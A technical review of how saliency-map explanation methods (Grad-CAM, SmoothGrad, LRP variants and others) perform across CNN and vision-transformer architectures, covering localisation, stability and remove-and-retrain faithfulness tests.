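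$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^{\top}\sum_j \phi(k_j)\,v_j^{\top}}{\phi(q_i)^{\top}\sum_j \phi(k_j)}$$

where $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are learned projections of the features. The network computes the two sums over $j$ once, and every position then draws on the same pair.

Nishankar and colleagues measured localisation with the Pointing Game, which counts how often the highest point of a map falls inside the box around the object. The stricter energy-based Pointing Game measures the share of a map's total that lies inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.61 on the first and 0.18 on the second. VarGrad, in the last column, adds noise to the image many times and maps the variance of the gradient.

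| Network | Box: input gradient | Box: RISE | Box: Grad-CAM | Outline: Grad-CAM | Outline: VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
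| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM falls from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, below the score of a random point. Its perfect scores elsewhere are less impressive than they look, because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average and tend to be central, so almost any compact blob near the middle will score well. In *HiLRP*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed blob in the centre, drawn without looking at the image, also reaches the top of the scale.

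Grad-CAM loses much of this advantage when measured by the outline scores. On the networks where it scored 1.00, it now scores between 0.51 and 0.60, and VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM still fails on EfficientViT, scoring 0.27 on the larger version.

EfficientViT's poor Grad-CAM maps are probably a failure of the method, not a sign that the network relies on the background, because two other methods show that it responds to the object. On EfficientViT-B2, the peak of the map fell inside the object's box in 90% of images with Integrated Gradients and in 88% with occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time and records the drop in the class probability.

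It is less clear why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. In the earlier benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found that the model has a final 7 × 7 grid of features, the same size as Swin's, which rules out the HiLRP paper's explanation that it has no such grid. They proposed that linear attention spreads information over all positions. Across 20 images, they found that the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much over the grid as in Swin. This lower variation may contribute to the failure, but global mixing alone doesn't cause it, because ViT-B/16 also mixes information across the whole image and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 there.

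Nishankar and colleagues ranked the explanation methods by Pointing Game score on each network, then correlated the rankings for every pair of networks to measure how well they transfer. The mean rank correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), on a scale where shuffled rankings average 0 and identical rankings give 1. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. How well a method localises on a CNN is therefore a weak guide to how well it will localise on another architecture.

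Some of the low correlation may come from the score itself. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92, so their order depends on differences of a few hundredths. The benchmark also didn't compare networks of the same architecture trained from different seeds, and two such ResNet-50s might rank the methods differently too. Preprocessing may also contribute. The benchmark normalised the images with the same ImageNet values for every network, but the HiLRP paper warns that this greatly reduces the accuracy of a network trained with other values and invalidates its maps. Any of the eight networks trained with other values would have been at a disadvantage.

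The benchmark's main faithfulness measure was uninformative. Mean Faithfulness Correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently above others across the networks, showed no difference (p = 0.57). This is unsurprising, because each trial removed only 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels (less than half a percent) and each correlation came from only 20 trials. The correlations had standard deviations between 0.22 and 0.25, close to the value of about 0.23 expected for unrelated quantities with that many trials.

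The result therefore doesn't show that the methods are equally faithful. A second measure, Faithfulness Estimate, removes pixels in groups and correlates each group's saliency score with the change in the output. It separated the methods somewhat better (p = 0.055 after correction for multiple tests), but Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The benchmark provides good evidence of which image regions the maps highlight on different architectures, but very little evidence of whether the maps are faithful.

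### One set of rules for every architecture

If methods fail because they assume a particular structure, one remedy is a method built from smaller parts that all the architectures share. HiLRP takes this approach. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score at the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. For a linear layer with inputs $a_j$ and weights $w_{ij}$, input $j$ receives

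$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}a_j}{\sum_{j'} w_{ij'}a_{j'}}\,R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the share that output $i$ already holds. Summing over $j$ shows that the total stays the same, a property called conservation. The finished map should therefore add up to the class score.

Existing versions lose this property on newer transformers, often without visible signs. Many of these networks contain normalisation steps whose output doesn't change when all their inputs double. For any such function $g$, the products of inputs and gradients sum to zero, $\sum_j a_j\,\partial g/\partial a_j = 0$, so a method that relies on those products gives a total of zero. Nishankar and colleagues observed totals that vanished or were several times too large on five networks, although the maps still scored well on localisation.

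HiLRP treats the normalising factor as a constant, which restores the total. Swin's shifted windows only rearrange positions, and patch merging is a linear layer, so neither needs a special rule. HiLRP scored 0.97 in the Pointing Game on EfficientViT, while Grad-CAM scored 0.55.

Conservation is a useful check, but it doesn't establish faithfulness, because a map that spread the class score evenly over all pixels would also add up correctly. HiLRP also treats the attention weights as constants, so it assigns a patch no relevance for directing attention to another patch. In one comparison, this rule retained 82% of the total, while an existing rule that passes relevance through the attention weights retained 29% but localised better on a ViT-B. The Pointing Game score of 0.97 on EfficientViT has the same limits as every other score on that test.

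### Class-specific maps and the choice of layer

A saliency map should also depend on which class it explains. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested this by computing two maps for each image, one for the network's most probable class and one for the runner-up, and measuring the overlap between the maps' top 5% of pixels. A method counted as class-specific on a network if the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

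They compared five relatives of CAM, which differ in how they weight the feature maps, with a new one called CASE. CASE takes the gradient $\gamma_u$ for class $u$ and removes the part that points in the same direction as $\bar\gamma$, the average gradient of the three classes that the network most often confuses with $u$:

$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle\gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

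The table shows which methods passed on ImageNet. The networks are all CNNs, and DenseNet-201 appears twice because Williamson and colleagues read its features at two layers.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Score-CAM | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
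| Ablation-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| LayerCAM | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

DenseNet's apparent advantage over ResNet and VGG depends on the layer used to compute the maps. At the last convolution, every method gave class-specific maps on DenseNet, while Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM failed on both ResNet and VGG. The result held when the researchers retrained DenseNet on another dataset with five seeds. But at DenseNet's final normalisation layer, just before the network averages its features, four of the six methods failed.

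Williamson and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of feature maps active at the last convolution, fewer than 20 per class, which they regard as highly selective. But each DenseNet layer adds a few feature maps to those from earlier layers, and in the standard DenseNet-201 the last convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 that reach the classifier. A saliency map computed there leaves out most of the evidence. It may instead differ between classes because it omits the features they share, even if the network relies on them.

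Faithful maps for different classes can also overlap. A network that has to choose between two breeds of terrier may use the dog's head as evidence for both, in which case the maps for both breeds should mark the same place. The coarse grid adds to the overlap, since 5% of the pixels correspond to about two and a half cells of a 7 × 7 grid.

The more class-specific maps showed no clear advantage when the pixels they marked were removed. On ResNet-50, removing the marked pixels lowered confidence by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, which is not a significant difference. On VGG-19, confidence fell by 0.132 with CASE and 0.154 with LayerCAM, even though LayerCAM had failed the class test on that network. The pixels that distinguish one class from its rivals are not necessarily the ones that most support the prediction.

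## Why do some networks' saliency maps change more under noise?

Equally accurate networks can also differ in how stable their maps are. If a clinic photographs the same skin lesion twice in slightly different light, one network may produce nearly the same map both times while another produces two quite different maps, even though neither changes its diagnosis.

### Measuring the change

Write $M(x)$ for the saliency map of an image $x$. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined Max-Sensitivity as the largest distance between $M(x)$ and the map of any image within a radius $r$ of $x$. Dividing by the length of $M(x)$ gives a relative change, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with the mean over random disturbances $d$:

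$$\text{Max} = \max_{\lVert d\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert M(x+d)-M(x)\rVert}{\lVert M(x)\rVert}, \qquad \text{Average} = \mathbb{E}_d\left[\frac{\lVert M(x+d)-M(x)\rVert}{\lVert M(x)\rVert}\right]$$

Nobody can try every disturbance, so researchers estimate the maximum from a sample, which may miss the worst case.

Neither formula accounts for whether the prediction changed. If noise changes the prediction from "benign" to "malignant", a faithful map may have to change too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested both kinds of noise. Their eight networks reached accuracies between 0.91 and 0.93 on a set of skin images in seven disease classes. They then altered the images and compared the maps before and after by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. The table shows two of the CNNs, ResNet50 and the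 newer ConvNeXt. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

| Alteration | Accuracy: ResNet50, ConvNeXt | Grad-CAM similarity: ResNet50, ConvNeXt | SmoothGrad similarity: ResNet50, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91, 0.93 | – | – |
| Lower contrast | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.60 | 0.62, 0.82 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77, 0.83 | 0.71, 0.45 | 0.61, 0.82 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.68, 0.38 | 0.61, 0.81 |

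Lower contrast hardly affected accuracy, but it changed ConvNeXt's Grad-CAM maps far more than ResNet50's. Compression and speckle lowered the networks' accuracy by 10 to 18 points, so some of the change in the maps under those two kinds of noise may reflect changed decisions.

SmoothGrad reverses the order of the two networks. Its similarities also stay almost constant however much the alteration harms the network. Even an attack designed to change the map without changing the class gave similarities of 0.62 and 0.81. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so if the researchers drew new noise for every map, much of the dissimilarity would appear even between two maps of the same unaltered image. Computing SmoothGrad twice on each clean image would measure how much of the dissimilarity comes from this noise.

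### Curvature

For the input gradient, stability depends on second derivatives. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the class score $S$, with entries $H_{ij} = \partial^2 S/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$. A small disturbance $d$ changes the score by about $\nabla S\cdot d$ and the map by about

$$M(x+d)-M(x) \approx Hd$$

A network's prediction changes only if another class's score exceeds that of the predicted class. The network can therefore have large second derivatives, which make its saliency map unstable under noise, while its predictions stay the same.

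Suppose two networks each take a single input $x$ and output "yes" when their score is above zero. The smooth network's score is $S(x) = x$, and the rippled network's is $S(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$. The rippled score has slope $1+\cos(100x)$, which is never negative, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and their scores never differ by more than 0.01. But the smooth network's gradient is always 1, while the rippled network's falls from 2 to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.031. At $x = 0.0157$ the rippled score's second derivative is −100, so increasing $x$ by 0.001 lowers the gradient from 1 to about 0.9.

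The rippled network's gradient is correct at every point, but it measures a slope that holds only over a tiny distance, so it provides little information about how the network separates "yes" from "no".

Under the same approximation, the largest change from a disturbance of length $r$ is $r$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$. For random directions, the root-mean-square change is $r\lVert H\rVert_F/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $\lVert H\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H$. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so if all the curvature lies in one direction, the root-mean-square change is about 1/388 of the largest. Nishankar and colleagues sampled three disturbances per image, so their Max-Sensitivity scores are probably closer to an average than to a true maximum.

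### Depth, activation functions and training

In a network built from ReLUs, $H$ is zero almost everywhere, because the network is linear until some unit switches on or off. The gradient then jumps. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, worked out how depth multiplies these switches. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if all of its units are on. Suppose that half the units in each layer are on for any one input, and a quarter are on for both of two given inputs. Of the paths on for the first input, the share also on for the second then halves with every layer. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is

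$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

In a network of ten such layers, the correlation is about 0.001. A skip connection, which passes a layer's input along unchanged as in a ResNet, raises the correlation to $(3/4)^L$ for $L$ layers. With batch normalisation as well, it falls only in proportion to $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales each layer's correction. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$.

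These results describe untrained networks and pairs of quite different inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to weaken during training. Repetto and colleagues tested trained networks, which provides a rough check. Under the attack on the map, the input gradient's structural similarity was 0.33 on the 16-layer VGG16, which has no skip connections, and 0.29 on ResNet50. VGG16 also scored higher on the other two datasets. But ResNet50 did better on all three by a second measure, which compares the maps after local averaging. Skip connections make much deeper networks possible, so a ResNet is not necessarily more stable than a shallower plain network.

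A smoother activation function also reduces curvature. Softplus, $\log(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$, is a rounded version of ReLU whose second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. (This $\beta$ sets how sharply the function bends and is unrelated to the scaling factor above.) *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) derives an upper limit on the second derivatives of a whole softplus network. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that gradient maps became more stable with softplus, with weight decay (which keeps the weights small), and with a training penalty on the size of $H$. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) learns $\beta$ for each layer during training and penalises high values. It also reports that stacking ordinary softplus layers makes a network unstable around zero, and proposes a centred version to prevent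 this.

Adversarial training has had less consistent effects. Yeh and colleagues found that it made gradient maps both more stable and more faithful by their measures. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary, adversarially trained and pruned versions of a VGG-16 that recognises American traffic signs, where pruning means removing the least important weights. The adversarially trained network produced noisier-looking maps than the ordinary one, with accuracies of 97.5% and 97.6% respectively. Stronger adversarial training made the maps look cleaner but lowered accuracy by about four points.

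Suwal and colleagues recommend pruning instead. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels, most pruned networks lost accuracy faster than the unpruned one, which they interpret as a sign that the pruned networks' maps are more faithful. It could also mean that pruned networks are more sensitive to missing pixels. They did not measure stability. They argue that pruning makes the map more stable by shrinking the gradient, but stability depends on how quickly the gradient changes, not on its size. A network that computes $100x$ has a large gradient and a perfectly stable map. Pruning can also harm explanations. In work they cite, removing unimportant neurons without further training left the predictions intact, but the explanations collapsed.

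### Grad-CAM++ on the vision transformer

The benchmark on ImageNet-S measured stability on eight networks. These are its mean Max-Sensitivity scores for five methods, where lower is more stable.

| Network | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | RISE | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.770 | 0.242 | 0.327 | 0.273 | 0.189 |
| Swin-B | 1.240 | 0.638 | 0.273 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
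| PVT-v2 | 0.892 | 0.254 | 0.280 | 0.182 | 0.174 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.804 | 0.275 | 0.444 | 0.211 | 0.226 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.123 | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.289 | 1.740 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.692 | 0.699 | 0.186 | 1.939 | 17.176 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.787 | 0.270 | 0.266 | 1.194 | 1.174 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.930 | 0.299 | 0.220 | 1.700 | 1.677 |

ViT-B/16 has the least stable maps under four of the methods and the most stable under RISE. Its instability therefore depends on the saliency method and isn't a general property of the network's behaviour. However, RISE maps score as more stable partly because they are nearly uniform, which makes a small change small relative to the map's norm.

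The most extreme score in the table belongs to Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16. Where Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and weights each position separately. With $A^k$ for feature map $k$, the weight at position $(i,j)$ is

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 S}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 S}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \displaystyle\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 S}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

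Nishankar and colleagues attribute the instability of Grad-CAM++ on ViTs to the denominator of its weights, which adds a sum to twice the second derivative. In a ViT, the class token draws on every patch through the softmax, so the sum has many terms of different signs and can nearly cancel the second-order term. If the second derivative is 1, for example, a slight disturbance that moves the sum from −1.9 to −2.1 changes the denominator from 0.1 to −0.1 and the weight from 10 to −10. Plain Grad-CAM passes through the same softmax but doesn't divide by such a quantity. In Swin-B and PVT-v2, they argue, attention is more local, so the denominator stays away from zero and the two methods score almost the same.

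The global-attention explanation works better for the ViT than for the other networks. The researchers read ViT-B/16's features before the last attention layer, but for the other networks they read the final grid, after all the attention layers. Derivatives with respect to that grid depend only on the layers after it, so the reach of earlier attention can't affect them. Global attention therefore doesn't explain why Grad-CAM++ is six times less stable than Grad-CAM on MaxViT-S.

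The way software usually computes Grad-CAM++ suggests another factor. It applies the formula to the exponential of the class score and treats the later layers as linear, which reduces the weight to

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

where $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient at that position. Because the method uses only positive gradients, the denominator can reach zero only if the features sum to a negative number. ResNet-50's final features come out of a ReLU and are never negative, while a ViT's can be. Swin-B's can be negative too, but with a readout that averages the grid, the product in the denominator is roughly one feature map's contribution to the class score. With about a thousand maps sharing the score, it will rarely get as low as −2.

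The scores behind the mean of 17.176 are also uneven. Nishankar and colleagues ran both methods again on 100 images. For Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16, the median score was 2.0, the mean 18.1 and the worst 523. The score was undefined for 12 images because their maps were constant. The map for a typical image is therefore far more stable than the mean suggests, though the median is still about eight times Grad-CAM's 0.24. On EfficientViT-B1, one image raised the Grad-CAM++ mean to 276, while the median was 0.71. On MaxViT-S, 78 of the 100 maps were constant.

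Some of the huge scores may come from nearly blank maps. The score divides the change in a map by the original map's length as a vector. If every map ran from 0 to 1, the score for a map of 224 × 224 pixels could not exceed 224. A score of 523 suggests that the rerun compared unscaled maps, where a nearly blank original has a tiny length and so inflates the score.

The rerun also undermines the result for plain Grad-CAM. In the main benchmark, its score was seven times higher on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. In the rerun, which used different code, the means were 0.27 and 0.32, so the ViT was slightly more stable. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the software and the choice of layer.

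VarGrad had an even higher mean than Grad-CAM++, 73.5 on Swin-B, though Nishankar and colleagues note that a few images dominate this mean. They suggest that the noise VarGrad adds pushes patches across the borders of Swin's attention windows. That can't be right as stated, because noise changes the values of patches and not their positions.

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues also measured stability on ImageNet in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* and found the opposite order for two of the methods.

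| Method | Nishankar and colleagues: ResNet-50, ViT | Kowsar and colleagues: ResNet-50, ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.770, 2.692 | 0.477, 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.273, 1.939 | 0.575, 0.400 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.242, 0.699 | 0.773, 0.897 |

The scales differ, so only the order within each pair is comparable. Kowsar and colleagues used 5,000 images and Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000, so sample size is unlikely to explain the reversal. Kowsar and colleagues' sensitivity score of exactly 0 for occlusion on ResNet-50 looks doubtful. They attribute it to the method's lack of randomness, but occlusion is just as deterministic on the ViT, where it scores 0.467, and its maps should still change when the image does. Until someone resolves the conflict, neither benchmark is good evidence that gradient or Grad-CAM maps are generally less stable on transformers.

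### What SmoothGrad repairs and conceals

SmoothGrad is the most common remedy for unstable gradients. It averages the gradient over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[S(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact input gradient of a different network, a blurred version of the original. For the rippled network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 shrinks the ripple to about 1% of its height. The gradient then stays between 0.99 and 1.01 instead of swinging between 0 and 2, so it describes the overall trend much better. But the rippled and smooth networks now get practically the same map, so you can't tell from it that the rippled one responds erratically to small changes.

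On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing lowered the Max-Sensitivity of the gradient, multiplied by the input, from 1.16 to 0.59. They also measured infidelity, the average squared error when the map $M$ predicts how the output changes under a disturbance $I$:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}M - (S(x)-S(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

It fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.24. On handwritten digits, smoothing the plain gradient reduced infidelity by more than half, from 4.12 to 1.84. Yeh and colleagues conclude that moderate smoothing can improve both stability and fidelity, and they prove this under certain conditions.

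The improvement from smoothing depends on what the map is supposed to explain. Infidelity here covers the effects of large disturbances, such as removing a square of pixels, and an average slope predicts these effects better than the slope at one point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that the real tension is between fidelity at the image itself and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. A user who wants to know what happens when a region disappears may prefer the smoothed map, while one who wants to know how easily the network could be misled also needs the unsmoothed gradient.

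Smoothing doesn't make two networks equally stable. In the benchmark on ImageNet-S, it lowered the scores of both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 by more than two thirds, but the ViT's score was still almost three times the ResNet's.

### Stable maps can still be uninformative

A constant saliency map is perfectly stable but explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues found that maps that do depend on the image can also become more stable without becoming much more useful. They trained two networks to more than 95% accuracy on pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied only on the image and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people then used saliency maps to judge which half a network relied on. They were right 47% of the time with the input gradient, 50% with SmoothGrad and 53% with Integrated Gradients, all close to chance. They were right 88% of the time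 with a map designed to minimise infidelity when either half is removed. That map had an advantage because its design already separated the two possible answers. Still, smoothing the gradient improved people's judgments by only three percentage points, even though the two networks relied on different halves of the picture.

Kowsar and colleagues report that faithfulness and stability were unrelated across their eleven methods, but their infidelity scores can't establish this. The scores on ResNet-50 all lay between 0.075 and 0.090, and they had rescaled every map to between 0 and 1. Infidelity compares the output change predicted from a map with the actual change, so rescaling the map and discarding its negative values removes the information the measure needs.

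Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, tried to build a measure that a constant map can't win. They altered images in ways the networks had met in training, such as flips, rotations and changes of contrast, and undid any flip or rotation on the map before comparing. Consistency $c$ is the average structural similarity of the maps when the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity $s$ is the average dissimilarity when the prediction changes, either because of the alteration or because the map comes from an earlier stage of the network's training. Unlike Max-Sensitivity, it is better when higher. COSE is their harmonic mean:

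$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2cs}{c+s}$$

A constant map has $c = 1$ and $s = 0$, so its COSE is 0.

Daroya and colleagues compared two CNNs, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, on five datasets. The transformers had higher average COSE scores for all seven explanation methods, and the paper describes their maps as more coherent. The suggested reason is that attention gives a transformer a view of the whole image, but the study did not test this.

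This finding need not contradict the instability of ViT-B/16 in the ImageNet-S benchmark, because the transformers' lead came mainly from sensitivity. For Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, the CNNs were the more consistent group, which fits the benchmark's main results. COSE can even increase when maps become less stable. Maps with a consistency of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3 have a COSE of 0.42. If noise makes all the maps vary more, so that consistency falls to 0.6 and sensitivity rises to 0.4, COSE increases to 0.48. The networks also only had to reach 75% average accuracy and were not matched for it, so some of the transformers' advantage may come from how well they classified.

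## What do retraining and weight randomisation show?

Stability tests slightly alter the image, whereas two other tests alter the network. ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the pixels that saliency maps rank highest in every image of the dataset, then trains a new network on what is left. The weight randomisation test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether its saliency maps change. Researchers designed both tests to compare explanation methods on a single architecture. When the tests are used to compare architectures, ROAR scores also depend on how well each architecture learns from damaged images, and randomisation scores on how it behaves with random weights.

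### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR because an ordinary removal test can't separate lost evidence from a network's reaction to unfamiliar images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked *t* percent of the pixels with the mean colour.
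3. Train a new network of the same architecture from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with several seeds and with *t* at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90.

Maps score better when accuracy falls further. Hooker and colleagues applied this test to ResNet-50 on three sets of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Their results make a strong case for retraining. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than a lack of usable information.

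The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks retrained with 90% of the pixels removed. Squared SmoothGrad squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and the Sobel filter only marks edges.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Sobel filter | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Input gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
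| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

Deleting the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest reduced the retrained network's accuracy less than deleting random pixels did. Ordinary SmoothGrad performed even worse on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, where the retrained network still reached 65.0% accuracy. Squaring the gradients before averaging them lowered that figure to 12.4%. Later work attributes much of this pattern to the test itself. Taken at face value, the results would mean that two of the best-known explanation methods identify important pixels worse than random selection does, and that squaring the gradients fixes one of them.

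### The new network may use other evidence

ROAR scores a network's maps by training a new network without the marked inputs, and never tests the original network. Network A from the opening example outputs $x_1$, although $x_2$ carries the same information. The correct map marks $x_1$ in every case, so ROAR deletes $x_1$. The new network learns to use $x_2$ instead and accuracy stays at 100%, so the correct map gets the same score as if it had marked nothing important.

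Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that duplicated information can hide the effect of a deletion. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for a map, and that testing several removal levels would reveal duplicates as a sudden drop. In the example, accuracy drops only once both features are gone, so the drop cannot show which of them A used.

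A fall in accuracy is also unreliable evidence. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a map can gain a better ROAR score while losing all information about the network. A simplified version of their example has two independent coin flips, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label that always equals $x_1$. Suppose a badly trained network relies on $x_2$. The correct map marks $x_2$, but a new network trained without $x_2$ uses $x_1$ and makes no errors. A map that marks $x_1$ whatever the network does gets a better ROAR score, because deleting $x_1$ reduces the new network to chance. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

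The new network causes a further problem when comparing architectures. Suppose architectures P and Q both reach 100% accuracy by using $x_1$, a compact spot, and both receive the correct map. This time $x_2$ is a faint pattern spread over the whole image, which only P can learn. After $x_1$ is deleted and both architectures are retrained, P returns to 100% while Q drops to 50%. Q's maps now look far more faithful than P's, although they are the same. Subtracting each architecture's random-order curve would not correct this, because random deletion leaves the spot in place in many images, so Q can still use it.

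Training the same architecture on both altered datasets would make the comparison fairer, but it would move the test even further from the two original networks. Hooker and colleagues used only ResNet-50, so their results can't be used to estimate how large the difference between architectures would be.

### The shape of the hole

Deleting pixels also adds the outline of the deleted area to an image. For example, a network might be trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object and ROAR paints over it, but the retrained network can use the position of the painted patch instead. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

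Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If $C$ is the class, $x'$ the altered image and $M$ the mask of deleted pixels, then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that any retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixels, which ROAR should measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The last term offsets the second when the mask is hard to recognise in the altered image. With a constant fill colour, a network can detect exactly which pixels are missing, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all the class information in the mask's shape.

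The leakage was large. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

ROAD (remove and debias) makes it harder to see which pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all the missing values together.

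Replacing the constant fill for removed pixels with the new fill changed the ranking of methods considerably. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, smoothed Integrated Gradients moved from last of four variants to first, and the VarGrad variant fell from second to last. Across eight methods, the correlation between the rankings from removing the most relevant pixels first and from removing the least relevant first rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

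The new fill also made retraining almost unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other, so ROAD leaves retraining out. ROAD evaluates a method in about 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. More importantly, it examines the network that the maps are supposed to explain. But these correlations are between rankings of explanation methods. Comparing two architectures would also require both to react equally to interpolated patches, and the earlier experiments with black squares are a reason to check this first.

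### Compact maps have an advantage

ROAD doesn't remove every effect of the mask's shape. Song and colleagues ran ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, with two kinds of deletion that don't depend on the network. After retraining, the network's accuracy was 71.0% when 50% of the pixels were deleted at random positions, but 28.2% when one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. With 90% deleted, accuracy was 62.0% for scattered pixels and 5.3% for a rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the pixels left after scattered deletion still convey most of the picture, while a large hole removes whole parts of the bird.

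Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad probably owe some of their advantage in Hooker and colleagues' table to the compactness of the regions they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely scattered pixels. They compared every method with removing scattered random pixels, but removing a random rectangle would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

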